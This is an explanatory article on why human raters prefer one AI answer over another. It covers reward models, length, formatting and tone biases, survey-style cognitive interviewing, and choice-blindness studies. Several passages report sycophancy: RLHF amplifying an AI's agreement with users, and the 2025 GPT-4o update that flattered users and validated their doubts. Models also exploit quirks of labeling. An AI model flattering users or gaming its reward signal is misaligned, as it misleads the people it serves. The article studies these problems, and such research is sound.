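# Checking why human raters prefer one AI answer over another: think-aloud, interviews and written reasons

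## Preference judgments and the question of why raters choose

AI developers use human opinion to train and test their systems. A person, called a rater, reads a prompt and two AI-written answers to it, then picks the better one. This choice is called a preference judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect many thousands of these judgments, train a second model to predict them, and then train the AI system to give answers that the second model scores highly. RLHF suits work that nobody knows how to mark automatically, such as writing a good poem or a clear explanation.

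Developers rarely record why a rater preferred one AI answer over another. Psychologists and survey researchers study people's reasons by asking them to think aloud as they answer, interviewing them afterwards, or having them write a line of explanation. Researchers can use the same methods with raters of AI output.

### From one choice to a score

Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* gives a small example with two answers about the capital of France. Answer A is "Paris." Answer B is "Paris – the capital since 987, home of the Eiffel Tower." The rater prefers B.

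Raters often mark a graded scale, such as five points from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Developers then usually discard the grades and keep only a binary label, with one answer "chosen" and the other "rejected". Lambert points out in the textbook chapter *Preference Data* that "chosen" means only that the rater preferred that answer to the other one shown, so both answers may be wrong.

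A reward model turns these labels into numbers. It is typically a language model that developers have modified to output a single score, *r*, for a prompt and an answer. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the scores to choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If answers A and B have equal scores, the probability that a rater prefers A is one half. It rises to 0.73 if A scores one point higher and to 0.88 if A scores two points higher. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten to both doesn't change it. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), an early and influential account of the procedure, describes this gap as the log odds that a human labeler will prefer one answer to the other.

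Training works in the opposite direction, from recorded choices to scores. Suppose the reward model initially scores the two Paris answers equally. The rater chose B, so a training step raises B's score and lowers A's. The change is larger when the model had assigned a lower probability to the rater's choice.

This calculation does not depend on why the rater chose B. One rater might have looked up the date and found it was correct. Another might have thought a one-word answer was curt. If B had been a bulleted list, a third might have liked the bullets and read no further. All three would produce the same label and the same adjustment. Some tasks let raters explain their choice, but the explanation tends to be optional. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, participants compared answers on a five-point scale and could add a note about their choice.

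Collecting more preference labels helps explain raters' choices only if the answer pairs separate the possible reasons. If the longer answers in the data are also the more accurate ones, a reward model that scores accuracy and one that scores length will predict the choices about equally well, however many such pairs are labelled. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that many reward functions explain the same preference data, so an irrelevant feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one.

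*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) tested how readily a reward model picks up such a feature. The researchers started with 71,600 pairs of answers and processed them to create a bias towards certain formats. An ordinary reward model trained on the result favoured the bold version of an answer 89.0% of the time and the list version 92.5% of the time. Because the researchers planted the bias, these figures don't measure how common it is among raters. Filtering the biased data reduced the formatting bias somewhat, but the reward model then did substantially worse on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, evidently because the discarded pairs also carried useful information.

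### What optimisation does to a small preference

Developers train the AI system to raise its score, so a mild fondness for bullet points among raters is a bigger problem than it would be if they used the scores only to describe what raters like.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the effect for an idealised version of training, in which the system maximises its reward while paying a penalty for drifting from the model it started as. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong.) Let *g* be 1 if an answer has some trait and 0 if it does not, and let β stand for how hard training pushes towards high scores. Then, for a given prompt,

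$$\text{share with the trait after} - \text{share before} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g,\; e^{\beta r})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r}]}$$

where the covariance and the average both run over the answers the starting model would give. The denominator is always positive, so the trait spreads exactly when answers that have it tend to carry a higher exponential weight, that is, when they are over-represented among the high scorers.

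Suppose half of a model's answers use bullet points, and bullets add one point to an answer's score regardless of content. At β = 1, the share of bulleted answers rises from 50% to 73%. At β = 3, it rises to 95%. This could happen even if no rater wanted it or liked bullets at all, because the extra point could come from a coincidence in the data, where the better answers in the sample were also the bulleted ones. Knowing raters' reasons would therefore not be enough to show what a reward model has learned, but it would help developers tell whether the problem began with the judgments or with the fitting, which need different fixes.

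This worry dates from the method's first use on language models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warned that it is "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of people who supplied its training labels. A good result shows that the model fits their judgments, but not that those judgments capture what anyone cares about, and training rewards the model for exploiting quirks of the labeling process.

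In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward signal. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check, and the clicks likely amplified the shift. Small-scale tests before launch had suggested that users liked the new version, and OpenAI released it on that basis even though some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off. A thumbs-up rates one answer rather than comparing two, but like a preference judgment it leaves out the reason, so it could mean that the advice was sound or that it was pleasant to hear.

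### Substance and surface features

Saying that a rater chose for the wrong reason requires some account of the right reasons. Here *substance* means the properties that the task asks raters to judge, such as correctness or usefulness to the person asking. A *surface feature* is a property that can change while the substance stays the same, such as length, formatting or a confident tone. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang illustrate the contrast with two imaginary systems in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, a post about a public site where visitors vote between anonymous models. One system writes correct code and factual answers but is terse, while the other is weaker on correctness but writes long, flowery, well-formatted answers. A single ranking by votes mixes the two kinds of merit, and raters do respond to both.

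Whether a feature is surface or substance depends on the task. Tone is a surface feature in an answer about tax deadlines, but it is nearly all the substance of a letter of condolence. Formatting can also be a merit. Someone typing commands into a terminal is better off with numbered steps than a paragraph, and a rater who prefers the steps for that reason is judging usefulness, as the instructions require.

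Length is a harder case. Answer B in the Paris example is longer because it contains two more facts, and cutting it to one word would lose them. Whether those facts are useful depends on what the person wanted. Adding a sentence of pleasantries to answer A would also make it longer, but almost everyone would call that padding. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) describes a test with AI judges in which the researchers asked models for concise answers, for detailed ones, or set no restriction. Detailed answers won most often and concise ones least, in line with the amount of information they contained. Li and colleagues concede a similar point about their own statistical correction for style. Step-by-step reasoning makes an answer longer and may also make it better, and a correction for length cannot separate those effects.

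Lamparth and colleagues offer a stricter definition. A feature is spurious if the true quality of the answer does not depend on it once the prompt and all the other listed features are held fixed. This definition is clear but hard to apply, because nobody observes true quality directly and preference data alone cannot fully identify which features are spurious.

Developers can make models worse by treating length as pure noise. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that some reward models whose makers had curated the data against verbosity now preferred concise wrong answers to correct ones. When Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with a length penalty, its answers got shorter, as intended, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Its multiple-choice accuracy held steady. A developer deciding whether to penalise length would therefore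 want to know what raters get out of longer answers, which preference labels alone cannot show.

### Cognitive interviewing

Survey researchers faced a version of this problem decades ago. A health survey asks thousands of people whether they have seen a doctor in the past two weeks, and the statistician receives a column of yeses and noes without knowing how each person understood the question. Lessler and Sirken's *Laboratory-based Research on the Cognitive Aspects of Survey Methodology* contrasted sampling, which had a scientific basis, with questionnaire design, which "remains essentially an art".

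In June 1983 a six-day seminar in St. Michaels, Maryland, brought together 22 people, among them cognitive scientists, survey researchers and government statisticians. The participants had taken the US National Health Interview Survey beforehand, and at the seminar they could watch videotapes of two volunteers answering it. According to the Committee on National Statistics' *The Seminar*, a concern throughout most of the discussion was what self-reports are good for and where they fail. What is now called cognitive interviewing grew out of this collaboration. A researcher tries a question on a small number of people and uses think-aloud and follow-up questions, called probes, to find out how they understand it and arrive at an answer. US agencies including the Census Bureau regularly use it to test questionnaires before sending them out.

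The practice is based on a model of how people answer questions, which Roger Tourangeau set out for the seminar in a paper printed in Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues' *Background Papers*. A respondent has to understand the question, recall the relevant facts, make a judgment if the question calls for one, and select a response. Each step can fail. With the doctor question, some people take "two weeks" to mean this calendar week and the last. Some remember two similar visits as one. Others recall a visit but misjudge its date, perhaps because emotionally striking events seem more recent than they were. Someone who gets all of that right may still leave a visit out to avoid embarrassment.

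The same steps apply to a rater, with some adjustment:

- **Understand.** The rater has to make sense of the prompt, both answers and the instructions, including words like "helpful". Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, observe that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. A rater who always reads it as "informative" will look perfectly reliable when researchers repeat the question, so consistency checks miss the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues name cognitive interviews among the tools that can catch it.
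- **Recall.** The rater needs whatever they know about the subject, and also needs to remember what answer A contained by the time they finish answer B.
- **Judge.** Somebody has to weigh a correct but curt answer against a fuller one with a doubtful date in it.
- **Respond.** A faint leaning has to become "slightly better" or "about the same", and a paid rater may wonder which the employer expects.

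Tourangeau added that people do not always follow this order, and some respondents pick an answer before the interviewer has finished the question. A rater could likewise choose B on seeing its layout and read on only to confirm that choice. The remedy depends on where the process went wrong. Clearer instructions will help a rater who misread "helpful" but not one who had no way to check the facts.

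In a think-aloud, the rater says their thoughts as they come while comparing the answers, without stopping to explain them. In a retrospective report, the rater describes that thinking after making the judgment. In a written rationale, the rater gives a short reason for the judgment, usually in a text box beside it.

The police "cognitive interview" is a different method, which the psychologists Edward Geiselman and Ronald Fisher developed in the same decade to help eyewitnesses remember more of a crime without hypnosis. Survey researchers use their cognitive interviews to learn how a person understood and answered a question.

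### Three questions about a reason

Suppose a rater prefers answer B and writes "more accurate" as the reason. That is the rater's stated reason, but the rater may have been thinking something else while choosing, perhaps that A looked lazy, and thought of accuracy only when asked to write a reason. Something the rater never thought about, such as B's length, may have caused the choice. In the sense that matters for training, a feature caused the choice if changing that feature alone would have changed the choice.

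A sincere rater's stated reason can differ from the cause of the choice, because people can be mistaken about themselves. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports an experiment in which raters did not notice that researchers had swapped their choices. A difference between the stated reason and the cause does not always mean that something went wrong. If numbered steps made an answer easier to check, the formatting caused the choice, but "clearer" is still an honest and accurate reason for it.

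A rater's written reason is direct evidence only of what the rater says. A think-aloud comes closer to what the rater was thinking, though people leave things out. To find out what caused a choice, researchers need an experiment in which they change one feature of an answer, keep the rest the same, and compare how often raters choose each version. Even then the result is usually an average, so researchers might learn that bold type changed ten choices in a hundred but be unable to identify those ten.

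There may also be no settled preference to explain. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden, and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater in an existing dataset who had scored one exchange, "Hello" followed by a stock greeting from the AI, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. An interviewer who asked that rater to explain the 50 would probably have got an answer, but it is hard to see what settled preference that answer could have described.

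## How far surface features and wording sway raters

Researchers can learn a lot about raters' choices without asking for reasons. They can label the answers in existing preference judgments for features such as length or agreement with the user, then use regression to estimate how much each feature shifts the odds that raters choose an answer. This is inexpensive and uses real judgments, but longer answers may also differ from shorter ones in unlabelled ways. Experiments that change one feature of an answer give better evidence about causes, but changing only one is hard.

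### Length and formatting

The crudest measure of whether length sways raters is how often they pick the longer answer. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023), 75 crowdworkers compared answers to 25 questions and picked the longer one 52% of the time, which is close to chance. But the answers came from more than a dozen models of very uneven quality, and a weak model's long answer may be bad, so raters could like length and still pick the longer answer only about half the time.

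Chatbot Arena, the public voting site, uses a correction called style control that tries to separate length from quality. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang described it in their 2024 post on style and substance. They start from the Bradley–Terry formula, give each model a strength *s*, and add terms for style:

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = s_A - s_B + \beta_1 z_1 + \beta_2 z_2 + \beta_3 z_3 + \beta_4 z_4$$

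Each *z* is the difference between the two answers in length, headers, bold text or lists, measured in standard deviations. The regression estimates the models' strengths and the style effects together, so the site can rank models by strength alone.

The coefficient for length was about 0.25, while those for the three kinds of formatting were about 0.03 or less. If two models are equally strong, a length advantage of one standard deviation raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. The same advantage in lists adds less than one percentage point. When the researchers left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to about 0.11, so most of the apparent appeal of lists came from the length of the answers containing them. Six points is a modest effect on a single vote, but controlling for length and formatting was enough to reorder the leaderboard. Small models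 with a chatty style, such as GPT-4o mini, fell, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

Training can turn a weak preference for length into a strong one. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied three datasets, including WebGPT, which has 19,600 examples with human preference labels. Raters of the WebGPT answers preferred the longer one only slightly more often than the shorter one. After RLHF, however, the average answer grew from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230. When the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. When they balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers had no advantage, the reward model's accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The reward model may have missed subtler reasons for the raters' choices, since it was small by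 today's standards and its accuracy was poor even before the data was balanced.

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, found that raters gave longer AI answers higher scores whether they read them or listened to them. They converted 100 pairs of answers to speech, then had one group read the answers and another group listen, 94 people in all. Each person scored answers on a slider from 1 to 100. For the same increase in length, scores rose by 4.92 points among readers and 3.52 among listeners. The difference between the groups was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and I would want a replication before relying on it.

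The written and spoken versions of each answer used the same words, so extra information in longer answers cannot by itself explain why length had a larger effect in text. Readers can see at a glance that an answer is long, and they can skim it, while listeners had to play each answer through at least once. Another possible explanation is that listeners took in less of a long answer and so got less benefit from it. The effect of length that remained among listeners could come from information, from an impression of effort, or from both.

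### Confident tone

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) varied the tone of a model's answers by adding hidden instructions to the prompt to sound either authoritative or cautious and unsure. One group of crowdworkers scored the answers for overall quality from 1 to 5, a second marked whether each answer contained particular kinds of error, and a third scored how assertive each answer sounded. The researchers then checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

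Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They reported a higher rate of factual error in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found a lower rate. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

Assertiveness and overall quality scores were highly correlated (0.68), but Hosking and colleagues point out that the influence could run in either direction, since good answers may also sound more assured. The hidden instructions also changed more than tone. Asking for caution raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and even with refusals excluded from the main analysis, the remaining answers differed in length and content. The study is more convincing on the narrower point that a confident tone makes errors harder to notice. When raters are later asked for their reasons,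 one who writes "more accurate" may therefore be sincerely reporting an impression that the tone created.

In the same study, the researchers sometimes showed raters an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, although they had been told to judge facts independently of the prompt. This suggests that a rater's impression of an answer's relevance can affect the accuracy score even when the two are scored separately.

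### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, ran a regression on 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of crowdworkers' preferences. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. With the other features held fixed, any single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by at most about six percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices not used to fit it, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

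That result became a common explanation for sycophancy, but it left open whether the users' claims were valid when raters rewarded agreement with them. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) addressed this by also labelling whether the user's claim was valid. An AI grader placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grader matched the majority human label in 92% of the 299 examples checked.

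The researchers applied the grader to three datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers judged answers as if they had written the requests themselves. Chatbot Arena has votes from the site's users, and Community Alignment has choices by annotators in five countries. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which raters preferred the more validating answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less validating one.

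| Dataset | All pairs | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for validation is weak. In Chatbot Arena, for example, the two answers were equally validating in just over half of the pairs, and the more validating answer won about 59% of the rest. Much of the preference also appears where agreement is appropriate. The exception is Chatbot Arena voters' preference for validation when faced with an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, which is +23.4, more than twice the site's overall figure.

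Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the difference between datasets partly reflects the rater's role. A visitor to Chatbot Arena may pick the answer they personally like, while an annotator on a project about values may think harder about which answer is right. The datasets also contain different prompts and different people, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the role. The margins also aren't adjusted for length or warmth, and validating answers may well be longer and warmer.

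### The setting of the task

Raters also respond to things outside the answers. In a separate part of their study, Koo and colleagues added a made-up statistic, such as that 85% of people believed one system was better. Crowdworkers sided with the supposed majority in 47% of comparisons, while the researchers expected roughly 25% from an unbiased judge. When the researchers instead added an irrelevant sentence about one system, such as that it liked oranges and apples, crowdworkers favored that system in 35% of comparisons, against the same baseline.

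The order of the answers also affects ratings. Raters in the text and audio experiment saw or heard the answers one after the other, and they scored the second one 2.61 points higher on average. Developers can shuffle the order so that neither answer benefits overall, but raters will still disagree because they got the answers in different orders.

Whether raters read or heard the answers affected their preferences more than length or order did. When Broukhim and colleagues averaged the scores within each group, readers and listeners favoured the same answer in only 53 of the 100 pairs. They agreed more often when the preference was strong. The favoured answer differed between readers and listeners in 68% of pairs whose prompt made sense only with the previous turn of the conversation, compared with 35% of pairs whose prompt stood alone.

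### Asking the same rater again

Looking for the reason behind a choice is only worthwhile if the choice is stable, and the simplest test is to have raters repeat the judgment. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time after three days. They repeated 73.9% of the choices they had marked "much better" but only 58.6% of those they had marked "slightly better", so the researchers tested their models only on the strong preferences.

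A little arithmetic helps with reading these figures. Suppose a rater leans towards one answer and picks it with probability *p* each time, independently. The chance of choosing the same side twice is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

which equals 0.68 when *p* is 0.8. If all pairs were alike and nobody declared a tie, 68% agreement would mean that raters picked their usual favourite four times out of five. For the slight preferences, *p* would be about 0.71. So these are real leanings, but a single label is a noisy record of them. With only 75 comparisons, the percentages themselves are also rough.

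Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two existing datasets. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the same person scored two similar items at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, where people chatted with AI models and scored the answers, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, the figure was 240 of 673 (35.7%).

Both percentages need to be read with care. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 people's ratings of how harmful 150 prompts to an AI seemed, so nobody was judging an answer. The researchers also deliberately chose many borderline prompts. The 673 comparisons come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judge that four of those pairs differ in meaning. For example, one prompt about cruelty to a cat is much more graphic than its partner, so a careful rater should score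 it higher. A stricter count that allows for such differences finds 78 strongly inconsistent cases, or 11.6%.

The PRISM figure is no more reliable. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers as well as identical prompts, so in the rest the rater may have been responding to a difference between the answers. In the same paper's robustness check, on a much larger set of 43,933 similar pairs, the rate was 54.9%. The share of inconsistent ratings evidently depends heavily on which pairs the researchers count.

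The three PluriHarms pairs that do mean the same thing offer a small test of wording. Two of the prompts ask for a way to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, in different technical language. The average harm score was 79.6 for one and 64.7 for the other, and one rater gave them 100 and 0. That looks like an effect of wording, since raters tended to shift in the same direction. For two versions of a question about reverse-engineering an app, 22.2% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3. The individual differences cancelled out and may have been ordinary noise. Nobody rated an identical prompt twice, so we can't tell how much scores would have varied without a change of wording.

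### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four types, which call for different remedies. They tried the scheme on PRISM cases in which one person gave clearly different scores to an identical prompt and answer from the same model. There were only 44 such cases.

| Type | What it means | Example of two scores from one rater | Cases |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no real opinion but has to answer | 89 and 15 for a correct explanation of whether you can bury a geocache | 25 |
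| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misreads the task or the answer | 47 and 1 for an answer that only repeated the prompt | 4 |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real attitude, which may still be unsettled | 63 and 85 for an AI agreeing with a political statement | 1 |

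One rater scored the same greeting at 10, 50 and 100, which counts as a non-attitude, meaning the rater had no stable opinion of it. A developer might drop such items, rewrite the instructions where raters misunderstood the task, and keep genuine disagreements as evidence that raters have different values.

The scheme is helpful, but the counts are weak evidence of how common each type is. The researchers selected only inconsistent cases, which excludes every stable preference. They also assigned types partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content, so it was almost automatic that all 18 inconsistencies on generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, were classed as non-attitudes. The person who scored the greeting at 10 may have been annoyed by something earlier in the conversation, or may have been using the slider to compare the greeting with another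 answer on the screen. Nobody asked the rater why, and the scores alone can't rule out either explanation.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. They measured inconsistency differently for this analysis, comparing how much a person's scores varied among prompts on the same theme with how much they varied among random groups of prompts that the person had rated. The more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. The researchers then compared simulated five-rater panels drawn from everyone with panels drawn from the consistent half.

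Ghafouri and colleagues report 17 flipped prompts in their appendix, which would be 11% of the full 150, so it is unclear what the 18.6% is a percentage of. The measure may also make raters look inconsistent when they carefully separate mild requests from severe ones within a theme, because their scores will vary. The simulation shows that the choice of raters can change the verdict, but it gives no reason to think the stricter raters were right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering this way would improve a reward model.

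### Consistent choices for the wrong reason

Averaging over more people makes ratings more reliable. In the text and audio experiment, the reliability of a single reader's scores was 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the average of about nine readers reached 0.74. But averaging evens out only the quirks that differ from person to person. If all nine readers are impressed by length, their average will still reliably favor longer answers.

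In an extreme case, a rater who always picks the longer answer without reading either will repeat every choice. A rater who carefully compares two evenly matched answers may well choose differently the next time. A developer who keeps only consistent raters could therefore keep the first rater and drop the second.

Researchers can't tell from a length coefficient of 0.25 whether raters took length as a sign of effort or learned something useful from the extra sentences. They can narrow this down with matched edits, adding padding to one copy of an answer and information to another. To learn what a particular rater made of the extra sentences, they have to ask, and the reply is useful only if the rater knows how those sentences came across to them.

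## Whether people can say why they chose

Psychologists have disagreed for half a century about how much people know about their own choices. In some experiments people confidently gave reasons that could not have been right, while in others they described their choices accurately. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experimenters asked about different kinds of influence.

### Reasons anyone could have guessed

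*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports the best-known experiment casting doubt on people's explanations of their choices. In a fake consumer survey, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, perhaps because they looked from left to right and held off deciding until the end. Nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it could have mattered when the interviewer asked.

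Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people in this situation work out what would plausibly make someone choose that way and report that, rather than consulting a memory of how they chose. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because of the people there may only have thought about why people generally enjoy parties, then checked that nobody they strongly disliked had come. This may still feel to them like looking inward. A rater could likewise write "more accurate" because accuracy is a sensible reason to prefer an answer.

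A reason that people reach in this way can still be true. In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later did a word association task. The researchers expected the pair "ocean–moon", for example, to make students more likely to say "Tide" when asked for a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the share of students who gave the expected word rose from 10% to 20% on average. Students almost never credited the word pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. But about half of those who gave the expected word would have given it anyway, so the reasons they gave may have been the real ones. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people in their experiments may often have been right that something else mattered more than what the researchers had varied.

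If people guess their reasons from common knowledge, an outsider should be able to guess them equally well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a job applicant's file. The researchers varied five factors: the applicant's looks, her academic record, whether she had spilled coffee at the interview, whether she had been in a car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers judged the applicant on four qualities and said how much each factor had influenced each judgment. Outsiders who had not read the file guessed how such factors would influence their own judgments. The table gives correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

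| Judgment | Readers' reports and actual effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers accurately reported what had influenced their judgments only when they judged intelligence, where everyone knows that academic credentials count, and outsiders' guesses were just as accurate. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

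The test is sensible, but this experiment is weaker evidence than the table suggests. Each correlation is calculated from only five points, one per factor, so a correlation of 0.11 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.86 to 0.90. The researchers also compared average reports with average effects, which would not reveal an individual reader who liked the applicant more because of the applicant's looks and knew it.

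Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, object to the stocking task too, calling it strange and contrived. They would have preferred a choice between real products of varying quality. But the task is fairly similar to what raters of AI output do. Both answers may come from the same model and barely differ, and the rater still has to pick one and perhaps explain why.

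*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), published in the journal *Philosophy*, argues that sceptics of introspection test whether people know the causes of a decision, when they should ask whether people know the decision process itself. For example, a shopper might truthfully report that she examined each pair of stockings in turn and that the last pair seemed best, without knowing that it seemed best because it was last. The article also argues that sceptics confuse introspection with reasoning about a choice or looking back on it.

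This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but it doesn't help a developer who needs to know the cause.

Nisbett and Wilson did not claim that people could never report accurately on their thinking. They had questioned people seconds or minutes after a choice, and they left open whether people would do better if a researcher interrupted them while they were choosing, or told them beforehand to pay attention to how they were thinking.

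### Defending the option one rejected

In the stocking experiment, the researchers had to find out what had influenced people's choices, which is usually difficult. Johansson and colleagues avoided this problem by secretly swapping the photographs people chose. In a 2005 experiment, they showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed the person the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it. Three times, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

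People noticed 13% of the swaps immediately, and 26% when the count included swaps they said later that they had noticed. In a second experiment with 80 people, the overall figure was 27.5%. The researchers named the failure to notice a swap *choice blindness*.

People who missed a swap usually explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. Someone who had picked a dark-haired woman might say that they loved blondes, which cannot have been the reason for the original choice. This is called confabulation, a sincere but false account of why one did something.

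Johansson and colleagues then looked for differences between the two kinds of explanation by comparing 228 explanations of real choices with 163 explanations of swapped ones on more than 30 measures, including hesitation, laughter and expressions of doubt. When people talked for up to a minute, those explaining real choices used slightly more nouns and positive adjectives. Neither difference would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for so many comparisons, and neither appeared in the explanations from 2005. The same kind of analysis found more than twenty differences between men's and women's explanations. People reading raters' reasons therefore can't count on an invented one to sound vague or unsure.

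Explanations of real choices may still be accurate, even if people invent reasons for choices they didn't make. Someone holding a photograph can describe what is attractive about the face whether or not they chose it, and will probably use much the same words either way.

Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2019), in *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?*, question whether people who miss a swap are wrong about their preferences. In another choice blindness experiment, people tasted two jams, chose one, and then explained their choice while tasting the other. Someone who chose grapefruit and then praised cinnamon-apple might have been mistaken about which jam they preferred, or they might have changed their mind without realising it. If they had changed their mind, the praise was an honest account of a new preference. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett cite an experiment in which people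 who chose again tended to keep to the swapped option, as would be expected if their preference had changed.

They also point out that the stocking experiment and choice blindness involve different mistakes. The shoppers knew which stockings they had picked but were wrong about why. People who miss a swap may be wrong about what they picked, which is weak evidence about whether they knew why they picked it. An interviewer who mistakenly shows a rater the rejected answer could also create a preference for it.

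### Swapped AI answers

*Aligning to Illusions* reports a choice blindness experiment with AI answers. Fifty people from Prolific, a site that recruits paid research participants, each compared 20 pairs of answers from the HH-RLHF dataset. They then explained ten of their choices in writing. For four of those ten, the page showed the answer they had rejected under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

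Raters flagged only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 raters flagged none. The researcher also sorted the reasons by which answer they described.

| What the reason matched | Example | Share of swaps |
|---|---|---:|
| Neither, because the rater flagged the swap | "This is not the answer I selected" | 9% |
| The answer the rater had chosen | It gave more detail about what Columbus wanted to do | 34.5% |
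| The answer on the screen | It had a clear list of steps, which the chosen answer lacked | 21% |
| Neither, because the reason was too vague | "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |

The reasons that matched the answer on the screen are the clearest cases of confabulation. One rater compared two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that described a link with the planet Venus. The other wrongly called Lucifer a planet. When the page showed the rejected answer, the rater praised it as "specific and accurate" for stating that Lucifer is the brightest object in the sky after the moon and sun.

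But of the 111 reasons for missed swaps that were specific enough to trace, 69 (62%) described the answer the rater had originally chosen. These raters evidently remembered something about that answer, and some may have written their reason from memory without rereading the answer on the screen. Raters therefore missed 91% of the swaps, but a much smaller share of their reasons were false. Even a rater who defended the swapped-in answer may have had a good reason for the original choice, and might have given it if the page had shown that choice.

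Some raters also noticed more than they reported at the time. Eleven flagged at least one swap, and another nine flagged none but described the manipulation in a final questionnaire. A paid rater who suspects a website has mixed up two answers may prefer to finish the job without complaining.

The design made swaps easy to miss because raters saw only one answer, without its A or B label, while writing their reason. Professional rating sites often keep both answers visible. Many of the preferences may also have been weak, since these raters agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time.

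The coding also adds uncertainty, because language models did most of it. They counted a swap as detected only if the rater explicitly wrote that the answer was not the one they had selected, so a rater who only criticised the answer on the screen counted as having missed the swap. The models also sorted the reasons into categories. The researcher checked their work by hand, but a later audit of the reasons matched to the answer on the screen still reclassified 13, which is a lot for a category that ended with 42.

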